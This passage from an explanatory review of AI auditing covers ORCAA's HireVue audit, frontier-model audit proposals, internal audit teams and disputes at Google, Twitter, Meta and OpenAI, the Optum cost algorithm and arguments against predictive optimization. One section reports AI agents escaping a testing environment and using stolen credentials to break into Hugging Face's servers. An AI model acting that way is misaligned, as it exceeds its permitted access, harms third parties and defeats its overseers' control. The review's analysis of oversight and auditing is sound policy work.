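| Not examined | HireVue's other assessments; its data and models, which ORCAA did not test independently |
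| Access to the report | Readers had to accept a non-disclosure agreement |
| Publicity | HireVue announced the results through its own public relations channels |

ORCAA's interviews may have revealed concerns that no test would find. But without testing the model, ORCAA could not establish how the assessment treated real candidates, and a finding about one assessment is weak evidence about the others. Raji and colleagues also cite criticism that HireVue drew attention to fairness and away from harder questions, including whether its product worked. An assessment could score men and women equally and still fail to predict who will do the job well.

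Auditors in Gujarat reported false pollution levels, but ORCAA could have described everything it saw accurately and the public would still have learned very little. Paying ORCAA from a central fund would have made it less dependent on HireVue, but would not have given it the models to test or let it publish the result.

Raji and colleagues also criticise the more open audit of pymetrics because the company helped frame the questions. This is a weakness, but readers of the published paper can at least see which questions the auditors asked.

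### Outside assessment of the most capable AI models

In 2026, American politicians and AI companies proposed several ways for outsiders to assess frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. These audits would look for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, or a model escaping its developer's control. A developer with billions of dollars at stake in a release has an even stronger motive than a textile plant to prefer a lenient auditor.

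On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: companies should monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary.

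Since the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, each company chooses its outside auditor, pays the fee and decides what the auditor may see. The board committee is better placed to receive bad news than the managers who built the model, but its members are still directors of the company. Nobody outside the company would repeat the tests. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the president also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, and that board could in principle repeat them.

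Desai (2026), the head of an auditing firm, similarly criticises the accord in *Schellman CEO* for not defining who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. The firm sells AI audits and would probably benefit from rules that favour accredited firms. Desai proposes standards for qualifications, methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent quality review. These would help, but the developer could still hire and pay the auditor.

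The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require some AI developers to hire a third party every year to audit whether they had followed their own published safety frameworks. It covers developers that have trained a model above a set amount of computing power, earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, but the developer may pay the auditor. The ban would stop an auditor from owning shares in the developer, but it would not remove the auditor's hope of being hired again the next year, which was the main problem in Gujarat.

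The bill has a stricter scheme for "very large" developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period. Independent verification organisations, licensed by the Commerce Department, would assess whether these developers' safeguards were adequate. To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its proposed tests and methods for approval. The department would also write rules on conflicts of interest and require licensees to report where their money comes from.

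The rule for losing a licence is the closest thing in the bill to Gujarat's pay for accuracy. The department must revoke an organisation's licence if models it has verified turn out not to be acceptably safe. The organisation can keep its licence by showing that it reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, which the developer failed to carry out. This gives it a strong reason to report what it finds, and perhaps to recommend more fixes than necessary to protect its licence. But the rule only takes effect if someone discovers that a verified model is unsafe. In Gujarat, the colleges returned to check within weeks. A dangerous flaw in an AI model might stay hidden for years, or be discovered only when it causes the kind of disaster the assessment was meant to prevent.

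An earlier version by the same sponsor, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), was a discussion draft from June. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the head of a federal AI standards centre would have licensed and overseen the verification organisations. IAPP's *A view from DC* adds that large developers would have needed audits twice a year and that the draft shielded the verifiers from liability. Such a shield could protect an honest verifier from a developer's lawsuit, but if it also blocked claims by people harmed after a careless assessment, verifiers would have less reason to be careful.

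Newsday (2026) reports that an executive order in June created a federal framework for vetting the national security risks of advanced models for up to a month before release. Developers choose whether to take part. Government reviewers do not depend on a developer for their next contract, which removes the usual conflict of interest. However, the framework was still not public in September, when a group of policy advocates asked the president to release it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Outsiders could not judge the tests without it. Government reviewers may also have their own reasons to be lenient, such as wanting American companies to stay ahead.

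| Arrangement | Who selects the assessor | Who pays | Who grants access | Who rechecks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's new rules | Researchers, at random | A central pool | The plant, under a court-ordered scheme | Engineering colleges |
| White House accord | The developer | The developer | The developer | A committee of the developer's board |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | The developer | The developer | The developer | For the largest developers, a licensed body reviews the safeguards but not the audit |
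| FRONTIER Act, licensed assessment | The Commerce Department decides who is eligible | Subject to funding rules the department would write | The developer | The department, through its power over licences |
| Federal review before release | The government | The government | The developer, if it takes part | Nobody outside government can tell |

Some states are considering schemes that could strengthen companies' incentive to shop for a lenient auditor. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes a model, promoted by the non-profit Fathom, in which companies volunteer for testing by outside panels and gain some legal immunity if they prove they meet safety standards. Fathom backed a California bill based on this model, SB 813. The bill's author has since begun combining it with a second bill, on standards for independent assessors, according to MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party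 assessments of AI systems* (2026). Immunity would persuade more companies to take part, but it would also make a pass more valuable, and so a lenient panel more attractive. The policy group CDT warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and signed the accord, told reporters it was only "a start". In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block risky training. Amodei is also an interested party because his company would be audited, though these rules would restrict Anthropic too.

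An evaluator who works inside a lab can see far more than one who only sends in test questions. The evidence on suppliers and credit ratings suggests that such an evaluator may also adopt the lab's views. That risk would depend largely on whether the lab or the government chose and paid the evaluator, how long the evaluator stayed, and whether anyone else repeated the tests.

The proposals also differ in what happens after a bad result. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares three of them, though Fathom campaigns for verification organisations and so has a stake in the comparison. The June draft would have let attorneys general ask a court to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic's proposal would let the government block or deter the release of a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky. OpenAI's would give the government only an advisory role. Gujarat's plants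 cut their pollution mainly where an honest report could get them closed, so a developer under OpenAI's plan would have the least reason to act on an honest assessor's findings.

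## Case reports and surveys of internal audit teams

An AI lab that lets in outside evaluators gives them part of the access its own staff have. *Who Audits the Auditors?* reports that first-party audits were common at large technology companies by 2022, and that Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Snap and Twitter all had teams working on them. Because a company employs its first-party auditors, it has more ways to influence them than it would a hired firm.

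### The case for auditing from inside

Most outside audits begin after release, when a faulty system may already have harmed people. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) argue in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* that a company's own auditors can start while a product is still being designed. Internal auditors can also test early versions of the model, which companies usually treat as trade secrets. If a face-analysis product fails on darker-skinned women, an outside auditor who discovers this can publish the error rate, but an internal auditor may be able to trace the errors to the training photographs and have those photographs replaced before launch, or persuade the company to drop the product.

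Eight of the paper's nine authors worked at Google. They present internal audits as a complement to external ones, because insiders' documents could later help outsiders if the company releases them.

### A procedure in five stages

The paper sets out a procedure called SMACTR, after the initials of its stages.

| Stage | What the auditors do | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Establish what the product is for, whom it could affect and which company principles apply | An ethical review and a social impact assessment |
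| Mapping | Find out who built each part, interview them and start a list of possible failures | A map of the people involved, interview findings and an overview of the system |
| Artifact collection | Check that the project's records exist, and request or write any that are missing | A checklist, with descriptions of the model and its data |
| Testing | Try to make the system fail in the ways on the list | Test results and a chart ranking risks by likelihood and severity |
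| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and agree on repairs with the engineers | A repair plan, a file of the project's history and a summary report |

The list of possible failures comes from safety engineering, where designers write down how a product could go wrong before anyone tests it. Auditors who do this can aim their tests at the worst risks instead of the ones easiest to measure. The project history file comes from the medical device industry, where US law requires manufacturers to keep one. An investigator can use it later to reconstruct the main decisions.

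Raji and colleagues illustrate the stages with two imaginary products. One is a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. The auditors notice that 77.8% of people in the training photographs are 45 or younger, and that the booth may not work for customers with autism or customers from cultures where people smile less in formal pictures. The company could retrain the model on more varied faces and leave the automatic trigger off unless the customer turns it on. The other product screens families for child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family, and a missed case could leave a child in danger, so the company might delay or cancel the project.

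These examples explain the procedure but can't show that it works, and the paper does not report a real product that a company changed or dropped because of it. The paper also doesn't specify how close two groups' error rates must be for a product to pass. It suggests that the field develop thresholds like those in safety engineering. Until those exist, whoever sets the threshold inside the company largely decides whether the product passes.

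### Where the employer can shape the result

Under the paper's procedure, the company decides which products to audit, so it could send the photo booth to its auditors and launch the screening tool without an audit. The company also writes the principles that the auditors use as their standard, and a principle as vague as "be fair" rules out very little.

Deadlines also affect audits. Raji and colleagues describe a proper audit as "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", whereas software teams release new versions quickly, and their records are often incomplete. If auditors spend weeks reconstructing those records and the launch date doesn't change, they will have less time to test.

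Lawyers can stop an audit before it begins. *Who Audits the Auditors?* reports that, according to Meredith Whittaker, company lawyers would not allow internal audits because they wanted to preserve "plausible deniability". The head of internal audit at a social media company had heard a similar argument, that if the company looked for a problem, it would find one and have to fix it. The lawyers have reason to worry, since a written finding of discrimination could help someone sue. But a company that avoids such findings doesn't learn which of its products discriminate.

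When an audit does go ahead, the employer usually controls the report. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) cites research reporting that outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible or independent, partly because companies rarely share the results. This distrust is reasonable even when the auditors do good work, because the public cannot tell whether a company that publishes a favourable audit has withheld unfavourable ones.

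Where an audit team sits in a company affects both its safety and its influence. The same head of internal audit said, "The safest place for us to live is in risk and compliance," but also called it the worst place, because the people who build models hate hearing from that department. A team that sits with the engineers may get more cooperation, but it may also answer to managers whose job is to launch the product. Those managers or their superiors decide promotions, budgets and dismissals.

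### Disputes at Google and Twitter

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the 2020 procedure, led Google's Ethical AI team. In November 2020, Google managers told Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the Google authors' names from it. The paper warned about the models' energy use and the biases they absorb from huge, poorly documented collections of text. Gebru set conditions, including an explanation of the review, and offered to agree on a leaving date if Google refused them.

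On 2 December, Google told Gebru that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect. Gebru said she had not resigned and Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI division, said the paper ignored relevant research and that its authors had submitted it for internal review a day before the deadline, although Google required two weeks. Members of Gebru's team replied that Google often approved papers at very short notice. Google also objected to an email to colleagues in which Gebru had criticised its diversity efforts.

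Google fired Mitchell on 19 February 2021, accusing her of copying confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. She had publicly criticised Google's treatment of Gebru and had reportedly been searching company messages for evidence of that treatment.

The disputed paper reviewed research on language models in general and did not audit a named Google product. When a company rejects a critical paper or an audit report, citing poor quality, outsiders have trouble telling whether quality was the real reason. Here they could at least read the paper. An academic conference accepted it, which weakens Google's objection to its quality but does not establish the managers' motives.

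In 2020, users complained that Twitter's image-cropping tool, which chose the part of a large picture to show in a preview, favoured white faces. Twitter's machine learning ethics team tested the tool on pairs of faces and published the results in May 2021. The team found an 8% difference from equal treatment in favour of women over men, and a 4% difference in favour of white people over Black people. It concluded that people should decide how to crop their own pictures. By then, Twitter had begun to show whole pictures in its phone apps. That summer the company released the code and, as *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes, offered cash prizes to outsiders who could demonstrate further bias.

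Twitter had published a finding, changed the product and let other people check the work. It probably helped that users had already complained in public, and that the company gave up little by showing whole pictures.

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. On 4 November the company laid off about half its staff, including nearly all of the ethics team, which left almost nobody to repeat the team's audits. Musk said Twitter was losing more than $4 million a day. The cuts reached every part of the company, so they are not evidence that he was punishing the team for a finding.

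### Research at Meta and dismissals at OpenAI

In November 2025, a court filing by US school districts suing Meta and other social media companies became public. It describes Project Mercury, a 2020 study by Meta researchers and the survey firm Nielsen, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and said they compared themselves with others less. The filing alleges that Meta then called off further work and blamed the result on negative press coverage, although some of its staff thought the finding was valid.

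Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed, and that the plaintiffs had chosen misleading quotations. Stone argued that people who already believed Facebook was bad for them would expect to feel better without it. The objection is serious because participants in such a study know they have quit. It is also a reason to run a better study, and the plaintiffs say Meta chose to stop. Their filing presents one side's selection from the documents and is not a court finding. Meta was free to end the research because no outside body had required it, whereas a court enforced the company's targets for housing ads.

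The OpenAI case also involved an outside auditor. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment. The agents had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

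About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and was trying to get AI companies to agree to keep their models' written reasoning readable so that people could monitor it. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. Forlini (2026) gives both sides' accounts in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

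| Person | What the researchers say | What OpenAI says |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | OpenAI gave the reason orally: the way Korbak had communicated with METR, which was part of the job | It has not linked the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident |
| Wang | OpenAI's stated reason was access to an executive's email, which the company had granted for recruiting and failed to remove on request | It has not given details |
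| Balesni | The three lost their jobs for putting safety before the company's near-term interests | The dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" |

OpenAI explained in general terms that an investigation had found a pattern of misconduct, with clear violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, answered on 8 October in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They write that Wang opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. They say that Balesni removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, and discussed the work with board members and senior executives. They also deny leaking a story about OpenAI's models to the press.

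Both accounts could be partly true. Someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing safety work, and a company can enforce a rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. According to the letter, OpenAI was developing its policies for the investigation as it went along, which makes an honest mistake more likely and a violation harder to define. OpenAI may have good reasons, such as staff privacy, for publishing no specific evidence, but without that evidence outsiders can't decide who is right.

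Korbak and colleagues fear that the dismissals will frighten the people who remain. That effect doesn't depend on OpenAI's motives. A researcher who doesn't know what the three did wrong may decide it is safest to tell an outside auditor as little as possible.

### What auditors told researchers

The four cases are public because they turned into disputes or, at Twitter, because the company chose to publish. They show how an employer can influence auditors, but not how often this happens. Internal audits seldom make the news when they lead to a quiet repair or when a manager suppresses them. Amazon's decision to drop its biased hiring tool, perhaps the best-known success of an internal review, became public only because people familiar with the project told Reuters.

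A survey can reach people whose work was never reported in the news. For *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Sasha Costanza-Chock, Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini held ten interviews and sent a questionnaire to contacts at 189 organisations. They received 152 responses, 56 of them from people who had taken part in an audit. Only 12 of those 56 described themselves as first-party auditors, so most of the results below combine answers from employees, hired firms and outsiders. Forty-three auditors answered a question about what they needed but could not get.

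| What the auditors lacked | Share of 43 auditors |
|---|---|
| A commitment from the auditee to fix problems within a set time | 65% |
| Power to require changes before deployment | 53% |
| Power to require changes to engineering practices | 51% |
| Reports of harm after deployment | 42% |
| The ability to publish a report | 37% |
| The ability to write even an internal report | 37% |
| Contact with the people who built or ran the system | 23% |

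No first-party auditor reported lacking the data or technical access they needed, compared with 58% of second-party auditors and 50% of third-party auditors. This supports the main argument for internal audits, but the first-party group had only 12 people, so the true share of first-party auditors who lack access could still be over 20%.

The auditors' main difficulty was getting anyone to act. Eighty per cent had recommended a change that the auditee did not make. Refusals may be less common than that figure suggests, because a single refusal is enough for an auditor to be counted. If auditees accepted nine out of ten recommendations, an auditor who had made 15 would still have about an 80% chance of at least one refusal. The lack of commitments to fix problems is stronger evidence of the difficulty, since it concerns the terms on which auditors work.

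Almost nine in ten respondents agreed that companies do not act on ethical problems with AI without public pressure. One internal audit lead at a technology company said the best way to get attention for an issue was a press report. However, internal auditors may lose their jobs for speaking to a reporter.

The gap between principle and practice was widest on disclosure. Most auditors (82%) agreed that they should publish at least something, but when the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their methods or results, seven gave a link to some documentation and four to actual results. Several blamed confidentiality agreements. Cathy O'Neil, who runs the audit firm ORCAA, said that clients would not hire her if she demanded disclosure. Every auditor named as the best in the field by more than one respondent had published an audit. Publishing also makes auditors better known, so this does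 not prove that those who publish do better work.

Respondents agreed on the broad shape of regulation but not on the details:

- 95% wanted the law to require audits, but 53% wanted this only for high-stakes systems and 42% for all AI systems.
- 82% wanted compulsory disclosure, but they split almost evenly between full results and key figures only.
- 47% wanted the law to define what an audit involves, while 53% preferred it to set standards and leave the definition open.
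- 86% held both the vendor of a tool and the client who uses it responsible for bias.

Official accreditation of auditors was among their lowest priorities. O'Neil feared that a legal definition would be too narrow, while Liz O'Sullivan, who ran the audit firm Parity, feared that without one, firms would rush to sell worthless audits. New York's hiring law has since given some support to O'Neil's fear, with its single narrow calculation, and to O'Sullivan's, with the audit based on random scores.

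Most of the survey's 152 respondents were researchers or campaigners, 90 were in the United States, and only three were regulators, so the 95% does not measure opinion in the technology industry. Auditors also stand to gain if the law creates demand for their services. Respondents' complaints about employers and clients deserve more weight than their policy preferences, because auditors know their own working conditions firsthand.

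### Safeguards from corporate auditing

Internal financial auditors have faced similar pressure for decades. Under their profession's standards, the head of internal audit reports to the board of directors as well as to management, and the board approves the audit budget and has a say in hiring and removing the head. Raji and colleagues note that these auditors typically have unrestricted access to records and staff. They also cite evidence that internal auditing has helped to control risk in finance, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals, though regulators inspect those industries too, so the results cannot be credited to internal auditing alone.

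There is evidence that having internal auditors report to the board, which seems like a safeguard, can lead them to give lower assessments of risk. Norman, Rose and Rose (2010) asked 172 experienced internal auditors to assess the risk of fraud at a hypothetical company. Some were to report to the board's audit committee and others to management. Those reporting to the committee assessed the risk as lower, apparently because they saw more personal danger in bringing it bad news. A real committee that had earned its auditors' trust might get franker answers.

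A board's independence also depends on its members. Musk dissolved Twitter's board after the purchase and became the sole director, so an ethics team that reported to the board would have been reporting to the man who was cutting its jobs. At OpenAI, Balesni's discussions with board members did not prevent the dismissal, although nobody outside knows what the board thought of it.

There is less evidence for protected budgets. Auditors in the 2022 survey ranked cost as one of their two biggest obstacles, along with companies not wanting an audit at all. A budget that only the board can cut would stop an annoyed executive from cutting a team's funding, but not a new owner or a board that wants savings.

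Whistleblower protection has been studied more, with discouraging results. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the employees who exposed a fraud under their own names, 82% said they were forced out or had their duties changed as a result. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care but only 14% in other industries. Health care whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money that the government recovers, so rewards may encourage people to speak more than promises of protection do. Other differences between health care and other industries could also explain the gap.

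Since January 2026, California has protected safety staff at the largest AI developers who report a catastrophic risk to the authorities or to someone in the company with the power to deal with it. The law does not obviously cover conversations with an outside evaluator, which Korbak says he was dismissed for. It would also do little for someone who found that a hiring tool was unfair, because it concerns catastrophes.

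Outside review has the best evidence, from the Gujarat experiment, although that experiment tested repeat measurements along with other changes. OpenAI is now trying a form of outside review. On 12 September 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators access like that of employees. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

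The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but it has not done so. They also feared that outside auditors would get much more limited access, and they may have been right about that. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than what Altman promised. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees that the pilot falls short of that promise, but welcomes it because the partners are credible and OpenAI invited them voluntarily.

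Two of the agreements deal directly with weaknesses of internal audits. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI reviewing the company's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. This checks the internal team's work, much like the repeat measurements in Gujarat, and Transluce plans to publish its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer stay, with six people working inside the company for four months. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least learn which parts of the company Apollo's staff could not examine. OpenAI chose the assessors for both pilots, which were still under way in early December.

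OpenAI's own safety staff could also use clearer rules. Korbak and colleagues ask the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. This would take little effort and would help both sides in a dispute, because employees would know what they could tell an auditor and OpenAI could point to the rule that someone had broken.

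## Arguments and cases on whether a system should exist

An independent auditor with full access and a cooperative auditee could still approve a system that nobody should use. People who ask whether a system is any good are often asking three questions at once. The table separates these questions for an example system, software that hospitals use to pick patients for extra care.

| Question | In the hospital | What an audit can contribute |
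|---|---|---|
| Does the system do well on its measure? | Does it predict patients' costs accurately for every group? | An answer, within the limits of the sample and the date |
| Does the measure stand for the goal? | Are the expensive patients the ones who need the care? | Evidence, if the auditor has separate data on the goal |
| Are the goal and the means justified? | Should a hospital ration nurses' time by a computer's score? | Facts about errors, harms and alternatives, for someone else to weigh |

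New York's impact ratios, the error rates in face analysis and Meta's variance figures all describe how a system performs on a given measure. They don't measure construct validity, which is the degree to which the quantity a system predicts represents what its users want to know.

### Predicting cost in place of need

American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The help is expensive, so hospitals use software to choose who gets it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of the most widely used products, Impact Pro, made by UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

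The researchers got their data from a large academic hospital that used the software. The records covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015, and included each patient's risk score, later costs, diagnoses and laboratory results. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether they would benefit.

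The score predicted cost well. Black and white patients with the same score later had about the same costs, so an auditor who tested only the cost predictions would have found little wrong. The researchers then compared the same patients' health and found that, at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 for white patients.

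Both results can be true because the American health care system spends less on Black patients than on other patients who are equally ill. The gap is about $1,800 a year for people with the same number of chronic conditions, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Poorer patients may struggle to reach a clinic or take time off work, and some doctors treat Black patients worse. An accurate prediction of cost therefore makes Black patients look healthier than they are.

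Morse reports in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* that Optum welcomed the finding that its model was "highly predictive of cost" but called the researchers' conclusions misleading. Optum said hospitals were supposed to combine the score with other information, above all the doctor's knowledge of the patient. That is a fair point about patients between the 55th and 97th percentiles, whose doctors were asked for a view, but it is weaker for those above the 97th, whom the hospital picked out by score alone.

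To see how much the target mattered, the researchers trained three models on the same data and changed only what each one predicted.

| What the model predicts | Black patients' share of the top 3% of scores |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

A better-known pair of figures, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, seems to come from a simulation, though *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) attributes it to a change of target. A summary by the health policy foundation NIHCM indicates that the researchers simulated swapping patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The 46.5% is a benchmark for selecting patients by health, and the new targets achieved only part of that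 increase.

Optum repeated the analysis on almost 3.7 million patients nationwide. Becker's Hospital Review's *Common healthcare algorithm biased, reduces care for black patients* reports that Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients, which confirmed the bias. Optum and the researchers then tried a target that combined predicted cost with predicted health, and it cut the excess by 84%, to about 7,800. That test used past records, so it does not show how many hospitals switched to a corrected version or whether more Black patients got a nurse. New York's regulators told UnitedHealth to show that the software did not discriminate or to stop using it, according to Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*.

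Obermeyer and colleagues could test construct validity because they had health records as well as cost data. Auditors of hiring tools usually lack comparable data. To find out whether a score measures job performance, they would need to know how well the rejected applicants would have done, and the employer never saw those people work.

The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of need, since someone who rarely sees a doctor collects fewer diagnoses. But laboratory results and other measurements showed that Black patients had higher average blood pressure and blood sugar across the whole sample, which suggests that the difference in illness was real. Another assumption is that the sickest patients gain the most from the programme. Records of who was ill can't establish that, and a hospital would need something like a randomised trial to find out.

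### An abhorrent system that passes its review

Few people would object to the goal of Optum's software. In their satirical paper *A Mulching Proposal*, Keyes, Hutson and Durbin (2019) imagined a company whose system has the worst goal they could think of, turning old people into food. The software searches social media data for people with few friends, checks photographs to see who looks over 60, and sends drones to collect anyone who meets both criteria. The company then asks researchers to make the system more ethical.

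The researchers test it for bias and find that it selects 44.6% of white cisgender men to be killed, but only 3.2% of white transgender women. The engineers add data on 3,000 more people, and the software now selects between 41.2% and 56.9% of every group. The rate for white cisgender men is still 44.6%, so the gap narrowed only because more people in the other groups are killed. This is an extreme case of the "leveling down" that Imana and colleagues warned about in housing advertisements. An auditor who applied the four-fifths rule to the people spared would get a ratio of 0.73, below the 0.8 threshold, and might ask the engineers to add more data.

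The company also adds an appeals process. Each victim has ten seconds to appeal to the drone. Relatives have 30 days to complain, after which the company offers them a replacement elderly person at a discount. Keyes and colleagues then raise the obvious objection that their review ignores whether killing old people is "morally obscene in principle".

One such example proves that fairness, accountability and transparency together are not enough to justify a system, but it is much weaker evidence about how real auditors behave. A reviewer who checked the project against criminal law would have rejected it immediately. The satire also relies on everyone agreeing that murder is wrong. People disagree about whether a city should use software to look for welfare fraud, and the satire offers no way to settle that disagreement.

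Some critics would settle such disputes by consulting more people, but a system can reflect the preferences of those consulted and still do terrible things to others. A sequel, *Slurry-as-a-Service* (2026), satirizes a version of the critics' idea. It describes an imaginary language model that serves a "full range of stakeholder preferences" by letting each society choose whom to mulch, including societies that want to get rid of women or immigrants.

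### Systems that do not work

A moral argument against a product may be unnecessary if the product is useless. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) complain in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that critics and policymakers usually assume AI products work and go straight to asking whether they are fair. Audits of hiring tools, for instance, tend to check the four-fifths rule and rarely mention whether the tools can identify good employees.

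The researchers took 283 failures between 2012 and 2021 from a database of AI controversies and sorted them by cause:

- The task is impossible. No software can read criminality from a face, because there is no plausible link to find.
- The developers built it badly. Idaho's formula for disability support relied on historical records, two-thirds of which the state had to throw out because of errors.
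- It fails in use. Police in Las Vegas used unsuitable photographs in almost half of their face-recognition searches in one year.
- The seller exaggerates. ScaleFactor claimed that its AI did small businesses' accounts, when dozens of human accountants did most of the work.

Some systems attempt tasks that are impossible for practical reasons. Raji and colleagues put many predictive policing tools in this group because the tools need accurate records of where and when crimes happen, and police have records only of the crimes that people report or officers notice. This is again a failure of construct validity, since the tools use recorded crime to measure all crime, and more computing power does not reduce the difference between the two.

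A British case shows what can happen when nobody checks whether a system works. After the BBC exposed cheating in English tests for foreign students, the testing company used voice recognition to look for people who had sat the test for someone else. It classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid, and the Home Office began cancelling visas without an expert opinion on the evidence. Experts' later estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. Applied to the invalid results, those rates would mean about 340 to 10,000 false accusations.

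An audit can determine whether a system works, and finding that it doesn't is often enough to reject it. Raji and colleagues say that a product that does not work does not belong on the market. But their argument covers fewer cases than it first seems to. The database they use is a collection of controversies, so it cannot show how many AI products fail. AI has also improved greatly since 2022, and some of their examples of weak language models are now out of date. Many products also work, but only a little. A fraud detector that does slightly better than chance might be worth having if a false alarm leads to a phone call, but indefensible if it leads to someone losing their home.

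### Predicting what someone will do

A system might work tolerably well and still be a bad way to decide what happens to a person. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, make this case against systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make decisions about that person based on the prediction. COMPAS, the reoffending score that ProPublica investigated, is one such system. Their definition excludes software that predicts which streets will have burglaries, because it decides about places, and software that marks essays by copying past markers, because it does not predict the future.

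"Against Predictive Optimization" reviews 387 reports, articles and web pages and identifies 47 systems that use machine learning to predict people's future outcomes and make decisions about them. It examines eight closely, including COMPAS, HireVue's hiring platform and Impact Pro, and argues that seven flaws recur.

| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may lead to a bad decision | Setting high bail for someone who seems likely to reoffend can make reoffending more likely |
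| The target may not match the goal | Impact Pro predicted cost in place of need |
| The people assessed may differ from those in the training data | In some places that use one pretrial score, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data |
| Individual futures are hard to predict | Epic's tool for predicting sepsis did much worse in an outside test than the company had claimed |
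| Adjusting the software does not remove inequality between groups | Oregon withdrew a tool for screening families after criticism of racial bias in a similar one |
| Proper appeals use up the savings | Dutch parents wrongly accused of benefit fraud had no effective way to correct the data |
| People respond to the rule | A proposed kidney transplant score would have rewarded patients whose kidneys failed earlier |

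A system can perform much worse than its developer claims, as Epic's sepsis tool did. Epic said the tool scored between 0.76 and 0.83 for how often it ranks a patient who develops sepsis above one who does not, a measure on which guessing scores 0.5. A 2021 study found a score of 0.63, when hundreds of hospitals already had the tool.

Much of the argument concerns the difference between predicting an outcome and intervening to change it. Defenders of prediction compare it to deciding whether to take an umbrella, where a good forecast is enough because carrying an umbrella has no effect on the rain. Wang and colleagues reply that they found no real policy problem like this. A judge who knows that a defendant may miss a court date still has to choose between detention, a text-message reminder and a lift to the courthouse, and the forecast does not show which would work. *Bridging prediction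 and intervention in social systems* (2025), a blog post about a working paper, makes the related argument that these systems should be judged as interventions and not only on their predictive accuracy.

Wang and colleagues imagine a US state that replaces its minimum driving age with a risk score to show how the flaws combine. The state hopes to cut teenage accidents by 15% while licensing 10% more teenagers. But the score favours rich neighbourhoods, so families move there or pretend to live there. Teenagers who pass think they are safe drivers and take more risks, while those who fail can't find out why.

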